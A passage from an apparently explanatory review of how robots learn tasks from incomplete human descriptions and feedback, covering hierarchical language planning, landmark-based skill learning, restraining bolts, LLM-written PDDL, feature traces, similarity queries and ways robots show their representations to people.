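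To train the system, Shi and colleagues recorded people controlling robots remotely and divided the recordings into labelled skills lasting about one to three seconds. Few of these recordings came with the kind of requests people make at home, so they gave a large vision-language model each skill's images and label and had it invent something a person might have said beforehand. For picking up lettuce, it might produce "Can you add some lettuce for me?"

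Hi Robot was tested on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries from a shelf, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running scored whether the robot's commands fitted the request and how many objects ended up in the right place. Hi Robot did substantially better on both measures than the low-level model on its own, which didn't react to corrections during a task.

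Part of that advantage could have come from the invented requests, so the researchers also trained a single-level model on them. That model still did worse than Hi Robot, and it often went back to clearing everything off the table even when the person had asked for only the yellowish things. Hi Robot checks the request again each time it chooses a command, much as Dietterich's taxi reconsiders its route after every move.

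These results support using an intermediate step in words, but they don't show that the robot needs two separate models. Shi and colleagues suggest combining them into one. The single-level models don't produce commands, so the evaluator had to guess the intended commands from the robot's movements, which makes those models' command scores less reliable. All the researchers worked at Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the system.

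When the researchers replaced Hi Robot's high-level model with GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model without the robot training, the commands often made no sense. One was to pick up the "bermuda triangle". Hi Robot's commands were correct over 40% more often on average than GPT-4o's. When an expert typed the commands instead, the low-level model carried them out almost perfectly. So for these tasks, steps in words can be enough to direct a robot, at least if they come from someone who knows which commands it can follow.

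Short commands still leave things out, and the low level doesn't receive the person's original request. If someone says "clear the table, but keep the cups well away from my laptop", and the high level turns this into "pick up the cup", the low level has no information about the laptop. The high level could steer the arm with smaller commands, such as "move the right arm to the left", which were part of its training data. But "well away" doesn't specify a distance, and a person might find it easier to push the arm to where they want it.

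The problem with the nearest door can occur here too. A low level that only has to pick up a cup might grip it in a way that makes it hard to empty later. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the two levels learn about each other's abilities only through the training examples. They suggest giving the high level more information about how well the low level completes each command.

The high level also receives only images and words, not the joint positions, so it chooses the next step with roughly the information a bystander would have. That may be enough for clearing a table. In the locked house, it would send the robot to the charging dock only if the images showed the battery level or someone told it to charge.

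## Learning from a person's incomplete description of the task

Someone who doesn't know that a robot runs on a battery won't tell it to charge. Their description of the locked house can still help because it covers the key and the door, but the robot has to allow for gaps when using it.

### Following the plan step by step

The most direct approach is to give the description to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, and have the robot learn an option for each action. *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) did this and also fed the rewards the robot earned back to the planner, so that it could look for a better plan. In one version of the taxi task, the reward for delivering the passenger rose from 20 to 30 if the taxi had passed through a particular square. A planner that couldn't learn always took the shortest route and missed the bonus, while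 the learning taxi found it by trying longer plans. But the researchers had written the description so that it recorded whether the taxi had visited the square, and the taxi only had to learn how much a visit affected the reward.

In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) let the robot choose the order of steps when the plan doesn't specify it. For example, an office robot has to fetch coffee before delivering it, but it can fetch the mail before or after the coffee. In the last of four office tasks, their learner needed 70,000 training steps to come within about 10 moves of the best route. A learner with the same options but no plan needed at least 1.8 million to do about as well.

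Their guarantee that the robot will reach its goal requires a "consistent" description, meaning that an option carried out as well as possible is certain to end and changes exactly the facts that the description lists. In a second test, a game in which the robot gathers materials and makes tools, the description wasn't strictly consistent. Carrying a piece of wood across a tool bench turned it into a plank, even if the robot needed the wood for something else. In this game, the learner that could reorder its steps did no better than the one without a plan. It improved when it checked which part of the plan was still valid and continued from there, but it didn't find high-quality policies.

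This approach fails in two ways in the locked house. The option for going through the door would stop only once the robot is inside with the door ajar, which never happens. An engineer could remove "ajar" from the stopping condition, which Illanes and colleagues allow, but the robot would still learn the quickest way to open the door, arrive with an empty battery and get stuck. Checking the plan wouldn't reveal this problem, because the check compares only the facts in the description, and the battery isn't one of them.

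### What the description has to get right

Guan and colleagues treat the description as evidence about the order in which things must happen, and don't assume the robot can carry out the actions described. Formally, the description consists of fluents, actions with their preconditions and effects, the facts true at the start, and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, with every precondition true when its action begins. The robot has a detector for each fluent that determines from the detailed state whether the fluent is true.

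The description has to meet two conditions:

1. The goal fact is true only when the robot has really achieved the goal.
2. At least one successful run makes the facts true in the order given by at least one of the description's plans.

Suppose the person mentions the key and the door but not the battery or the key's colour. Their plan is to pick up a key, open the door, go through and walk to the destination. In a successful run, the robot picks up the red key, charges, and then does the rest in the same order. Charging doesn't reverse any steps in the plan, so the description passes. It also passes despite the mistake about the door, because the plan puts "ajar" before "at the destination" and the door is briefly ajar as the robot goes through.

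The description would fail if the person thought the dock was behind the locked door and said the robot must open the door before charging. Every successful run charges first, so no run would fit any of the plans.

These conditions are much weaker than the five standards for merging states. Merged states may call for different actions, as long as the description still distinguishes success from failure. The guarantee is also weaker, since it ensures only that the description leaves open at least one way of reaching the goal, not necessarily the best one.

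### Landmarks as subgoals

A description can allow many plans, and the robot doesn't know which of them fits a successful run. Guan and colleagues therefore use only what all the plans have in common. A landmark is a fact that becomes true at some point in every plan. If one landmark comes before another in every plan, that order must hold in the plan that fits.

To test whether a fact is a landmark, we can delete every action that makes it true and see whether the planner can still reach the goal. In the description without a battery, no plan reaches the destination without "door open", so "door open" is a landmark. If the person had also mentioned a window, the robot could get in without opening the door, and only "inside the room" would remain a landmark. The researchers keep the goal and the landmarks that are preconditions of some action. This removes "door ajar", which no later action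 requires.

Each landmark becomes a subgoal. If the robot learns only one option, or skill, per subgoal, its skill for "has a key" will fetch the nearest key, and its skill for "door open" will skip the charging dock. Both skills satisfy the description but make it impossible to finish the job.

### Several ways of opening a door

The robot instead learns several skills for each landmark and earns more when they end in different detailed states. For a landmark f, the reward for a skill z that ends in state s is

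$$R_f(s)=\begin{cases}1+\alpha\log p(z\mid s) & \text{if } f \text{ is true in } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here p(z | s) is the probability that the robot was using skill z, given that it ended in s. The robot estimates this by counting how often each skill ends in s. The logarithm is zero if no other skill ends there, and negative otherwise. The researchers keep the second term above −1, so reaching the landmark always gives a positive reward.

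Suppose the robot has two skills for "door open", α is 0.5, and both skills go straight to the door. Each skill accounts for half the arrivals in the state "open, battery empty", so each receives a reward of 1 + 0.5 × log 0.5, or about 0.65. If the second skill visits the dock first, it ends in "open, battery charged", and each skill receives 1. The higher reward encourages the robot to learn to open the door with a charged battery, even though the person never mentioned batteries and the reward has no term for them.

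At this stage, the robot has no information about which ending is more useful. A high-level learner learns this by choosing one skill for each landmark and collecting a reward at the destination. Only the skill that charges first lets the robot continue, so the learner comes to choose it. It doesn't need to read the battery either, because it can base its next choice on a record of the skills it has already used. This record serves the same purpose as the one bit of memory that helped the robot at the junction.

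The detour to the dock also delays the reward. With γ = 0.99, the increase from 0.65 to 1 makes up for a detour of up to 42 moves, but with γ = 0.9 it makes up for only four. Guan and colleagues argue that a skill always gains by ending where no other skill does, but their proof leaves out the length of the detour.

The robot also needs enough skills to cover the possible endings. Two are enough for a door with two endings. If the robot doesn't know how many endings there are, it can start with a few skills and add more until it finds no new endings or reaches a set maximum. But a real house would have far too many endings. If the robot could also change ten irrelevant details, such as whether a particular lamp is on, there would be 1,024 endings with a charged battery and 1,024 without. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that learning could become intractable, because their reward encourages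 the robot to explore every difference equally. A physical robot exploring this way would also break things, such as dishes.

The endings have to differ in details the person left out. In *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning*, Achterhold, Krimmel and Stueckler (2022) also reward a robot for learning diverse skills, but they count only differences in a list of known facts. Their robot arm plays a game in which pressing a field switches it and its neighbours on or off, and the list contains the state of every field. This works well when the list is complete, and they demonstrated it on a real arm. If the list for the locked house left out the battery, both ways of opening the door would count as the same outcome.

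### Three simulated tasks

Guan and colleagues tested their method in the house and in two games, each with a description that contained errors.

| Task | What the description gets wrong | What the robot has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| House, first version | Any key opens the door | Only the red key works |
| House, second version | There is no lock and no battery | It needs the red key and a charge |
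| Making a ladder | One piece of wood is enough | It has to collect several before processing them |
| Mario game | There is one key, and the ladder lasts | There is a second, hidden key, and the ladder breaks after one use |

In the Mario game, the player has to go down to fetch the keys and come back up to open a door. The description mentions only the ladder. A player who climbs down the ladder can't return, so the solution is to go down through a tube and save the ladder for the way up.

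Neither version of the house matches the example with the key, the door and no battery. The first description includes an instruction for the robot to charge. The second leaves out so much that its only landmarks are "inside the room" and "at the destination", so a single stage has to cover everything from finding the key to getting inside.

The researchers compared their method with four others:

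- a learner that follows the plan step by step, like those of Yang and Illanes
- a learner with one skill per landmark
- Q-learning with potential-based rewards for reaching landmarks
- Q-learning with a reward only at the goal.

The researchers ran every method with ten random seeds. Their method solved all the tasks with high success rates, and the other four methods failed. In another version of the Mario game, where the state was an image, their method succeeded 90% of the time. To count endings in that version, they grouped similar images and treated each group as one state.

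When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, their method, the plan-following learner and the learner with one skill per landmark all succeeded 100% of the time, so the errors in the descriptions explain why the latter two failed. The learner with one skill per landmark is the most informative comparison because it had the same subgoals and kind of high-level learner as the researchers' method and lacked only the diverse endings. It failed in every task with a faulty description.

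However, the tasks were well suited to the method. The researchers modified the games so that the obvious way of reaching a subgoal would ruin the rest of the task, which the comparison methods can't handle. They also wrote the descriptions themselves. People unfamiliar with the method might leave out other things, or get the order wrong, which the method can't correct. In the main tests, the researchers gave the standard version enough skills to cover every possible ending, which requires knowing the task. The version that adds skills as it goes doesn't depend on this.

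The method also needs a detector for every fact. The researchers assumed these detectors were available and suggested using trained classifiers. If a classifier labeled a closed door as open, the robot would receive a reward for stopping in front of it. The robot also can't check beforehand whether a description meets the second condition, because that would require an example of a successful run. If training fails, the robot can't determine whether the cause is a flawed description or too few skills.

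### When the person sees something the robot doesn't

Conversely, the person's description can depend on facts the robot can't observe. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) study this case in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. In their version, an authority writes rules about one set of features, and the robot learns from another.

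Their example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can observe its own position and the locations of people and items, but not anyone's identity or age, or what they have already received. The authority wants it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. A separate program, the bolt, observes the missing facts and converts the rules into a small machine whose state records the robot's progress in satisfying them. The robot receives that state as an extra feature, along with a reward when it satisfies the rules. It never receives the missing facts, and nobody has to write a translation between the two sets of features.

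In a simulated party with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rules after about a minute of simulation. The same bolt can also work with different robots. In the game Breakout, two players with different abilities learned to clear the bricks from left to right with the same bolt.

The party was easier than it sounds because the guests sat in fixed places. The robot could learn that serving beer at a certain table never earns the reward, without knowing anyone's age. If the guests changed seats between parties, the robot couldn't tell from its features or the record of its progress where the minor was sitting. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the bolt's signal. But one step of the proof assumes that the hidden facts add nothing to what these already predict, which isn't true when guests move around. The researchers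 also say they can't guarantee that the robot will obey the rules, even after training.

A bolt also treats its rules as correct. In Guan and colleagues' method, the description affects the robot's search, while the reward at the destination determines which skills the robot keeps. A bolt adds a reward for following its rules, so a mistaken rule can change which policy is best.

### Descriptions written by language models

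Guan and colleagues expected some faulty descriptions to come from language models instead of directly from people, and several groups have since used models to write task descriptions. These descriptions are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists actions with their preconditions and effects. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a language model drafts the PDDL files and revises them using external tools. This method produced applicable plans for 89.6% of the problems tested. The planner's guarantees apply only to the task as the model wrote it.

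*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a planner to catch errors such as undeclared objects or missing initial facts, which can make a problem invalid or unsolvable. Such a check wouldn't catch a missing battery. The description of the locked house has no formal errors, and a planner can solve it easily, but the plan fails in the house.

To find such an omission, the system has to compare the description with what happens. *PSALM-V* (2025) reports that descriptions a language model writes in a single attempt are "brittle", but that repeatedly correcting them through interaction with a simulated environment produces accurate ones. The method uses symbolic planning, so the corrected description still has to contain everything the plan depends on.

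*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the description to guide reinforcement learning. A language model turns a request and an image into a chain of subgoals. It also writes the detectors as short programs, which removes some of the work that Guan's method leaves to people. The learner is given the current subgoal in words and receives extra reward for each subgoal it reaches. In three difficult grid tasks with keys and doors, it scored nearly perfectly, while the comparison methods learned nothing.

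Before training, a second model criticises each draft, and a person can correct it. If both overlook the battery, the learner has to compensate for the omission. It may succeed, because it still observes the full state and receives the task's original reward. Creus Castanver and colleagues state that the extra rewards preserve the best policy if the subgoals are well designed, but this does not guarantee the same for faulty subgoals.

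*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of recovery. A language model reads the manual of Craftax, a survival game, and proposes skills with preconditions and effects. The player learns the skills by reinforcement learning, and the language model then corrects its proposals by comparing them with the first successful runs. It examines whole runs because the start and end can be misleading. For example, if the description lists two pieces of iron where three are necessary, the player may occasionally succeed by finding another piece on the way.

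These corrections concern facts that the description can express, which often don't include the player's health. To account for health, Zabounidis and colleagues also count rewards from later skills towards earlier ones. A player who collects iron but ends up badly hurt next to an enemy will earn less later, so it learns to protect its health while collecting iron, even though "has iron" is true whether or not it is hurt.

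The same principle could teach a robot to charge its battery. Suppose opening the door earns 1, reaching the destination ten moves later earns another 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Opening the door with an empty battery is worth 1, because the robot can't go on to the destination, and opening it with a charged one is worth 1.90. A 20-move detour to the dock reduces the value of the second option to 1.56, which is still more than 1, so the robot should make the detour. Unlike a reward for diverse endings, this gives the robot no incentive to take the lamps into account.

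The system collected diamonds in 88.2% of attempts in a simpler version of the game, 1.9 times the rate of the best comparison method. In the full game, it reached an area called the Gnomish Mines 9.1% of the time, which earlier methods never did. To save time, it can reload a saved game at the point where a new skill begins, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

It also needs some successes before it can correct anything. The language model revises a skill's description only after the player has succeeded once, and later rewards can't influence an earlier skill until the player earns some. A robot that always opened the door with an empty battery would never succeed, so its mistake would go uncorrected. It would first have to open the door with a charged battery by chance, or have a reason to try different ways of opening it, as Guan's robot does.

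## Teaching the robot which aspects of the task matter

The player in Craftax learned to protect its health because poor health reduced its later rewards. But if a household robot gets the same reward for reaching the table by any route, it can't learn from that reward to keep coffee away from a laptop. Its owner has to teach it that the laptop matters, and a demonstration shows this only indirectly.

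Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argue that people give demonstrations to show how to do a task, not what matters in it. They propose that people first give input only about the representation, which the robot then uses to learn tasks from demonstrations or corrections. In a dissertation with the same title, Bobu adds that no dataset of human behaviour can reflect every person, home and task, so the robot should look for a shared representation together with the people it works for.

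Bobu and Peng point out that people are imprecise at giving a robot numbers, such as how close the mug is to the laptop on a scale from 0 to 1, and that doing so for thousands of arm positions is too much work. Researchers have therefore looked for questions that are easier to answer.

### Guiding the arm away from the laptop

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, introduced the feature trace, in which a person guides the robot from a position where a feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop:

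1. The owner places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.
2. The robot assumes that closeness falls along each trace, so every earlier position should have a higher value than every later one.
3. It trains a small neural network φ to reproduce this ordering. It also trains the network to give all the starting positions similar values, and likewise all the end positions.
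4. It adds φ to its list of features and uses corrections or demonstrations to learn how much the new feature matters.

In the third step, the network's values determine the probability that position s has more of the feature than position s′:

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Training raises this probability for pairs where s came earlier in the trace. It pushes the probability towards one half for starting positions and for end positions.

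A trace of 31 positions contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give the network 4,650 comparisons. These are less informative than 4,650 separate answers because all the pairs from one trace lie along a single path. If the owner always moved the arm to the left, the traces wouldn't show whether the feature was distance from the laptop or distance to the left.

The researchers taught a real robot arm six features and checked each against the correct formula at 10,000 arm positions. The follow-up paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, reports that four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to the laptop. A feature that also penalised passing between two objects needed more traces, and the robot learned only its general shape.

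### One push, with and without the feature

Suppose the robot is carrying a mug over the laptop and its owner pushes the arm aside. The robot represents path length but not laptops. It chooses the path with the lowest total penalty, and each metre adds a penalty of 1. With invented numbers, the two paths compare as follows.

| | Planned path | Path after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Length in metres | 1.0 | 1.2 |
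| Closeness to the laptop, added up along the path | 2.0 | 0.5 |

After a push, the robot adjusts its penalty weights θ by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\big[\Phi(\text{pushed path})-\Phi(\text{planned path})\big]$$

where Φ is a feature's total along the path and α is the learning rate, here 0.2. If length is its only feature, the weight on length falls from 1 to 0.96. The straight path still has the lower penalty, so the robot goes over the laptop again next time. After 25 such pushes the weight reaches zero, and with any more the robot starts to prefer long paths everywhere.

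Now suppose the owner has taught the robot about closeness. This feature's weight starts at zero, and the robot learns from the original push again. It changes only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, because earlier research found that people tend to correct one thing at a time. The weight on closeness rises to 0.3. The straight path now has a penalty of 1.6 and the pushed path has a penalty of 1.35, so one push is enough for the robot to keep away from the laptop.

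The robot could also skip the feature and learn the reward directly from demonstrations. It would then have to learn from the same data both what closeness is and how much it matters. A demonstration that avoids the laptop might also suggest that the owner likes curved paths.

Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the real arm in three tasks, each with one unknown feature.

| | By way of the feature | Directly |
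|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 traces, plus pushes to set the weight | 10 full demonstrations |
| Average positions per trace or demonstration | 39 (31 in the follow-up paper) | 61 |
| Error in the learned reward | Lower at every amount of data | No steady fall as demonstrations were added |

The direct learner also had the known features, and the researchers gave it the most informative demonstrations they could. They acknowledge that the direct learner might catch up if it had more data. The comparison favors traces in one respect, because the true reward was a weighted sum of features much like the ones the traces taught.

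Part of the advantage probably comes from every trace starting right above the laptop. Good demonstrations stay away from the laptop, so they contain little information about that area.

The 12 novices who taught features with a simulated arm gave ten traces for each of three features. The rewards built on their features were more accurate than those learned directly from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. But an expert gave the pushes that set the weights, so the study didn't test novices on the whole procedure. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found it frustrating to give them with a mouse.

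### Asking which behaviours are alike

A person giving a trace has to single out one feature at a time. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the robot shows three trajectories and the person only has to pick the two that are most alike. For example, two paths may pass the laptop at a safe distance on opposite sides, while a third follows the first closely but goes over the laptop. The first and third have similar coordinates, but someone who cares about the laptop will pick the first and second.

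A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. If the person picks A and B over C, training reduces

$$\max\{d(A,B)-d(A,C)+m,\,0\}+\max\{d(A,B)-d(B,C)+m,\,0\}$$

where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a margin. The sum reaches zero once C is further from both A and B than they are from each other, by at least m. The robot then keeps this network fixed and learns each person's reward on top of it by asking which of two trajectories they prefer.

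Separating features from preferences is useful because preferences change more often. Someone may want a favourite mug carried low over the table in case it slips, but high when steam from a meal makes it hard for the robot to see. Height matters in both cases, so the robot needs only a new weight for height.

In simulation, Bobu and colleagues trained the network on 100 to 1,000 answers from a program that judged similarity by four features. In a small grid, a few hundred answers were plenty. For a robot arm whose trajectories had 2,037 numbers each, 100 answers were too few to help, but with 1,000 the representation predicted the true features and new preferences better than any alternative. The alternatives included networks trained on the same number of preference answers, which often did worse than a network with random weights. The researchers suggest that these networks had learned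 features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data, and that such a bias is worse than no training.

Ten people, most of them with technical backgrounds, then gave 100 answers each about an arm with two relevant features. The resulting representation predicted the features twice as well as a random one. It also led to more accurate rewards, but the effect was much smaller than in simulation. A representation trained without one person's similarity answers did about as well when tested on that person's preferences, so a new user may benefit from other people's answers. The study compared the method only with a random network, the best realistic alternative in simulation, so the method's advantage over other ways of using people's time remains untested with real people.

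### Ranking videos by preference

Both of these methods start from known positions of the arm and objects. Tian and colleagues, whose triplet definition of alignment compares videos, also built a method that learns from camera images:

1. A person ranks three videos of the task by how much they like them.
2. The robot takes a vision network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusts its last layer, so that videos the person ranks close together get similar representations.
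3. It compares its own attempts with demonstrations the person likes. An algorithm pairs up the frames of the two videos so that the total difference between their representations is as small as possible.
4. The robot earns more reward the smaller that difference is, and learns a policy by reinforcement learning.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal at the same time. With 150 rankings, it succeeded about 70% of the time, which was comparable to training on the true reward. None of the other methods got much above 10% in the same training time. With only 25 rankings, the success rate was about 45%.

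One of those other methods used the same 150 rankings to predict the reward directly from images. It had learned to focus on irrelevant parts of the image, while the aligned representation focused on the objects and the goal. Doubling the rankings to 300 improved this method, but it still performed much worse than the aligned one. The comparison isn't quite even, because the aligned method also used ten expert demonstrations to compute its reward. But the demonstrations can't explain the whole difference, since several other vision networks used the same kind of reward and still failed.

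The representation also transferred between robots. When the researchers trained it on videos of one make of arm and used it to compute rewards for another, success rates were again close to those from the true reward.

The rankings again came from a simulated person, and the policies received the exact positions of the objects, so images affected only the reward. The results show that rankings can contain enough information to align a visual representation, but not how many rankings a real person would have to give.

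These rankings also mix which aspects of the task matter with how much each one matters. If the owner stops caring whether the objects arrive together, the representation may emphasise the wrong aspects, and the robot may need new rankings. Similarity answers should be less affected by this, though some people in the similarity study found it hard not to weigh one feature against the other.

### Letting a language model choose

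Much of what matters in a task is common knowledge. Nobody should have to give ten traces to explain that an orange is a fruit. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, use a language model to supply such knowledge:

1. A program lists the objects in the camera image with their colours and positions.
2. A language model receives an instruction, such as "bring me a fruit", and decides which types of object and which colours could be relevant.
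3. The program blacks out everything else in the image.
4. The robot learns from demonstrations to choose actions from the reduced image. It never receives the instruction itself.

The experiments used a simulated tabletop world with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures, so one instruction could require 110 yes-or-no decisions. GPT-4 made these decisions for 13 instructions, including "bring me the heart" and "rotate something I can put food in". Robots then learned each task from 10 to 50 demonstrations.

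The researchers compared this with abstractions made by hand by having 18 people type their own lists of relevant objects and colours for the pick-and-place tasks. The same people also corrected lists that GPT-4 had drafted. Robots trained with GPT-4's lists did about as well as those trained with people's, and people spent significantly less time when GPT-4 wrote the draft. Robots that learned from the full image and the instruction, with no abstraction, did worse at every number of demonstrations tested. They also coped less well when the researchers changed the objects' colours or added a distracting object.

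Peng and colleagues write that a robot will fail if its abstraction lacks a necessary feature, but they didn't test this by deliberately removing features. The lists they publish do contain omissions. When asked for a consonant with a warm colour on it, GPT-4 left out the tiger, magma and brick textures, which the researchers had counted as warm. If the robot's camera showed a brick-textured R, the program would black it out and the robot would have nothing to pick up. The researchers' own list of consonants for the same task mistakenly omits the letter T, which GPT-4 included.

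GPT-4 was a 2023 model, and current ones may well make fewer such mistakes. The harder problem, which a better model doesn't remove, is that people leave things out of their instructions. In the study's sweeping tasks, the instruction named the object to avoid, as in "sweep the block without touching the pan". But someone who says "bring me my coffee" doesn't mention the laptop. If the language model keeps only the mug and the table, the laptop disappears from the image, and no number of demonstrations will teach the robot to go around it.

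One way to reduce this risk is to give the robot the full image alongside the reduced one, so that the abstraction serves more as a hint than a replacement. In the tests with changed colours and added objects, robots with both images also did better than those without an abstraction. Another way is to have the person check the list, which Peng and colleagues recommend when mistakes would be serious or when people want different things. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) builds on their method by making the abstraction depend on the person's preferences as well as the instruction.

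The method also worked on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which learned to bring fruit and throw away drinks from a single demonstration of each task. Most of its failures happened because the program that describes images couldn't name an object properly. Some features have no name. Peng and colleagues mention that relative position, such as closeness to a laptop, is hard to capture in such a list. The list can include the laptop, but the robot has to learn the right distance from it some other way.

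### Can people say what matters to them?

All these methods assume that people can express what matters to them once someone asks the right question. The studies test only part of that assumption. The researchers told participants which features to teach with traces, and described the two relevant features before asking for similarity judgements. Bobu and colleagues admit that, for the similarity judgements, they had almost "engineered" what people had in mind. The people who typed lists for the tabletop tasks decided for themselves what was relevant, but they chose from a printed menu. So there is evidence that people can convey a feature that someone has pointed out, but hardly any that they can convey one they use without noticing.

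This may not matter much for the laptop, because the robot asks for traces right after a correction it can't explain, and someone who has just pushed the arm away usually knows why. Comfort is harder, because a person may dislike the way a robot moves around them without knowing what would make it better, and then they can't give a trace. Similarity judgements are more promising here because the person doesn't have to name anything. But they get harder when the trajectories differ in several ways at once, which is likely if nobody knows which differences matter. Bobu and colleagues suggest asking in rounds, so that each set of questions focuses on what earlier answers showed to be important.

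A designer can sometimes provide structure that people can't put into words. Bobu and Peng describe work on emotional styles of movement, in which the robot places words like "happy" and "sad" on three scales from psychology: valence, arousal and dominance. People only have to describe a movement in ordinary language, and each description also helps the robot with every other emotion.

None of these methods can draw out what a person never thinks about, such as the battery in the locked house. Traces partly avoid this problem because they add a feature to the ones the robot already has. With the other methods, the robot can lose the battery reading if it relies only on what it learned from people.

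Users may also disagree about which features matter. The similarity study's answer is that people share features and differ only in how they weigh them, so everyone can contribute to one representation. The result for people whose answers the researchers had left out supports this, but all ten participants had heard about the same two features. If half of a robot's users care only about the laptop and half only about the mug's tilt, the groups will pick different pairs when they see two paths that match in tilt and two that match in distance. Their answers will partly cancel out if the robot pools them. A representation with both features would serve everyone, but the robot would need either enough questions in which only one feature varies or a record of who gave each answer.

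Then there is the effort.

| Method | Input about the representation | Further input for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | About 10 guided movements per feature | Pushes or demonstrations |
| Similarity judgements | 1,000 answers, shared by ten people | 70 preferences per person |
| Ranked videos | 150 rankings, all simulated | 10 demonstrations |
| Language model | One instruction | 10 to 50 demonstrations in simulation |

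The rows are hard to compare because guiding an arm takes longer than clicking on a video. If each similarity answer takes ten seconds, 1,000 answers would take one person nearly three hours, or ten people about 17 minutes each. Robots could also request fewer traces and similarity judgements by asking only about cases they are unsure of. The researchers propose this for both but haven't tested it.

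Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will use what it learns. Ten traces to teach closeness to a laptop are a lot of work for one cup of coffee, but worthwhile if the same feature helps when the robot waters the plants, clears the table and works for the next person in the house. The feature has to be accurate enough to carry over to those tasks.

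## Showing the person what the robot represents

A person who never thinks about a robot's battery won't teach the robot about it, whatever questions the robot asks. But if the robot already reads its own charge, it could tell the person about the battery, which would change only the person's model. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) lists as an open question how robots can communicate their task representations to people.

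### Where Sophie looked

Sophie, the simulated robot that learned to bake a cake, originally gave her trainers no warning of what she would do next. In a 2008 study, Thomaz and Breazeal had her look at the objects involved in each action she was considering before she chose one. If the bowl, tray and spoon all seemed equally promising, she looked at all three. A long pause therefore meant Sophie was unsure, and gave the trainer time to point out the right object.

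*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the gaze reduced redundant guidance from trainers but didn't further improve Sophie's learning. The project's own page, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, is more favourable overall, saying that an agent designed around people's teaching habits learns more quickly. Both can be true if the guidance sped up learning and the gaze mainly saved trainers from giving advice Sophie didn't need.

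### Two bar charts

Li and colleagues studied an agent that learned to play Tetris from people's feedback. They used TAMER, a method in which the agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Unlike Sophie, it doesn't add up future rewards, so steady encouragement can't make it prefer to go on forever.

The researchers recruited 70 people online and analysed data from the 51 who trained an agent properly. Participants could train their agents as often as they liked for a week. A control group of 16 saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the remaining 19 saw a bar chart of its uncertainty.

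The uncertainty bar measured how unfamiliar the current situation was. The program found the three most similar situations in which the agent had already received feedback and combined their distances from the current one:

$$U=0.55\,d_1+0.30\,d_2+0.15\,d_3$$

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest. If the distances are 10, 20 and 30, the bar has a height of 16. If the trainer now gives any feedback, the current situation itself joins the list at a distance of 0, and the bar drops to 6. Praise and blame have the same effect on the bar, so it falls even if the feedback is wrong.

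| | Control | Lines cleared | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time compared with control | – | 2.2 times more | 1.3 times longer |
| Feedback compared with control | – | 1.7 times more | 3.9 times more |
| Lines per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts made people train for longer and give more feedback. The agents whose trainers saw the uncertainty bar cleared the fewest lines, even though they received the most feedback. Li and colleagues conclude that "you get what you measure", because trainers who saw the bar tried to lower it. To check this explanation, they added random feedback to the control group's data 25% of the time where trainers had given none. Agents trained on this data scored about as badly as those in the uncertainty group.

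But the differences in lines cleared weren't statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the group that saw lines cleared and p = 0.24 for the group that saw uncertainty), although the abstract presents the first group's result as an improvement. The simulation shows that distraction could produce such a gap, but the observed gap may be due to chance. The study does establish that showing people something about the learner changes how much they teach.

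Neither chart showed trainers the 46 features the agent used to describe the game, which included the heights of the columns and the number of holes. A trainer could see that a situation was unfamiliar to the agent, but not which features made it unfamiliar. Similarly, a household robot that displayed "unsure" at the locked door wouldn't tell its owner anything about batteries.

### Trading places

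Teammates sometimes learn each other's jobs by swapping roles. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with 36 people and an industrial robot called Abbie. The person's job was to place screws in three positions, and Abbie's was to drill them. Some people wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was in place, while others preferred to place all three first.

Participants trained with a virtual Abbie, which started with a policy that clearly differed from what they wanted. In the cross-training group, each round had two phases:

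1. The person placed screws and Abbie drilled. Abbie updated its estimates of what the person would do next, which are the transition probabilities T of its MDP.
2. They swapped jobs. Abbie placed screws in the way it expected the person to, and the person drilled. For each drilling action the person chose, Abbie raised the reward for that action in that situation by a fixed amount.

Abbie then computed a new policy from the updated T and R. In the comparison group, the person always placed the screws and rated each of Abbie's actions as good, neutral or bad.

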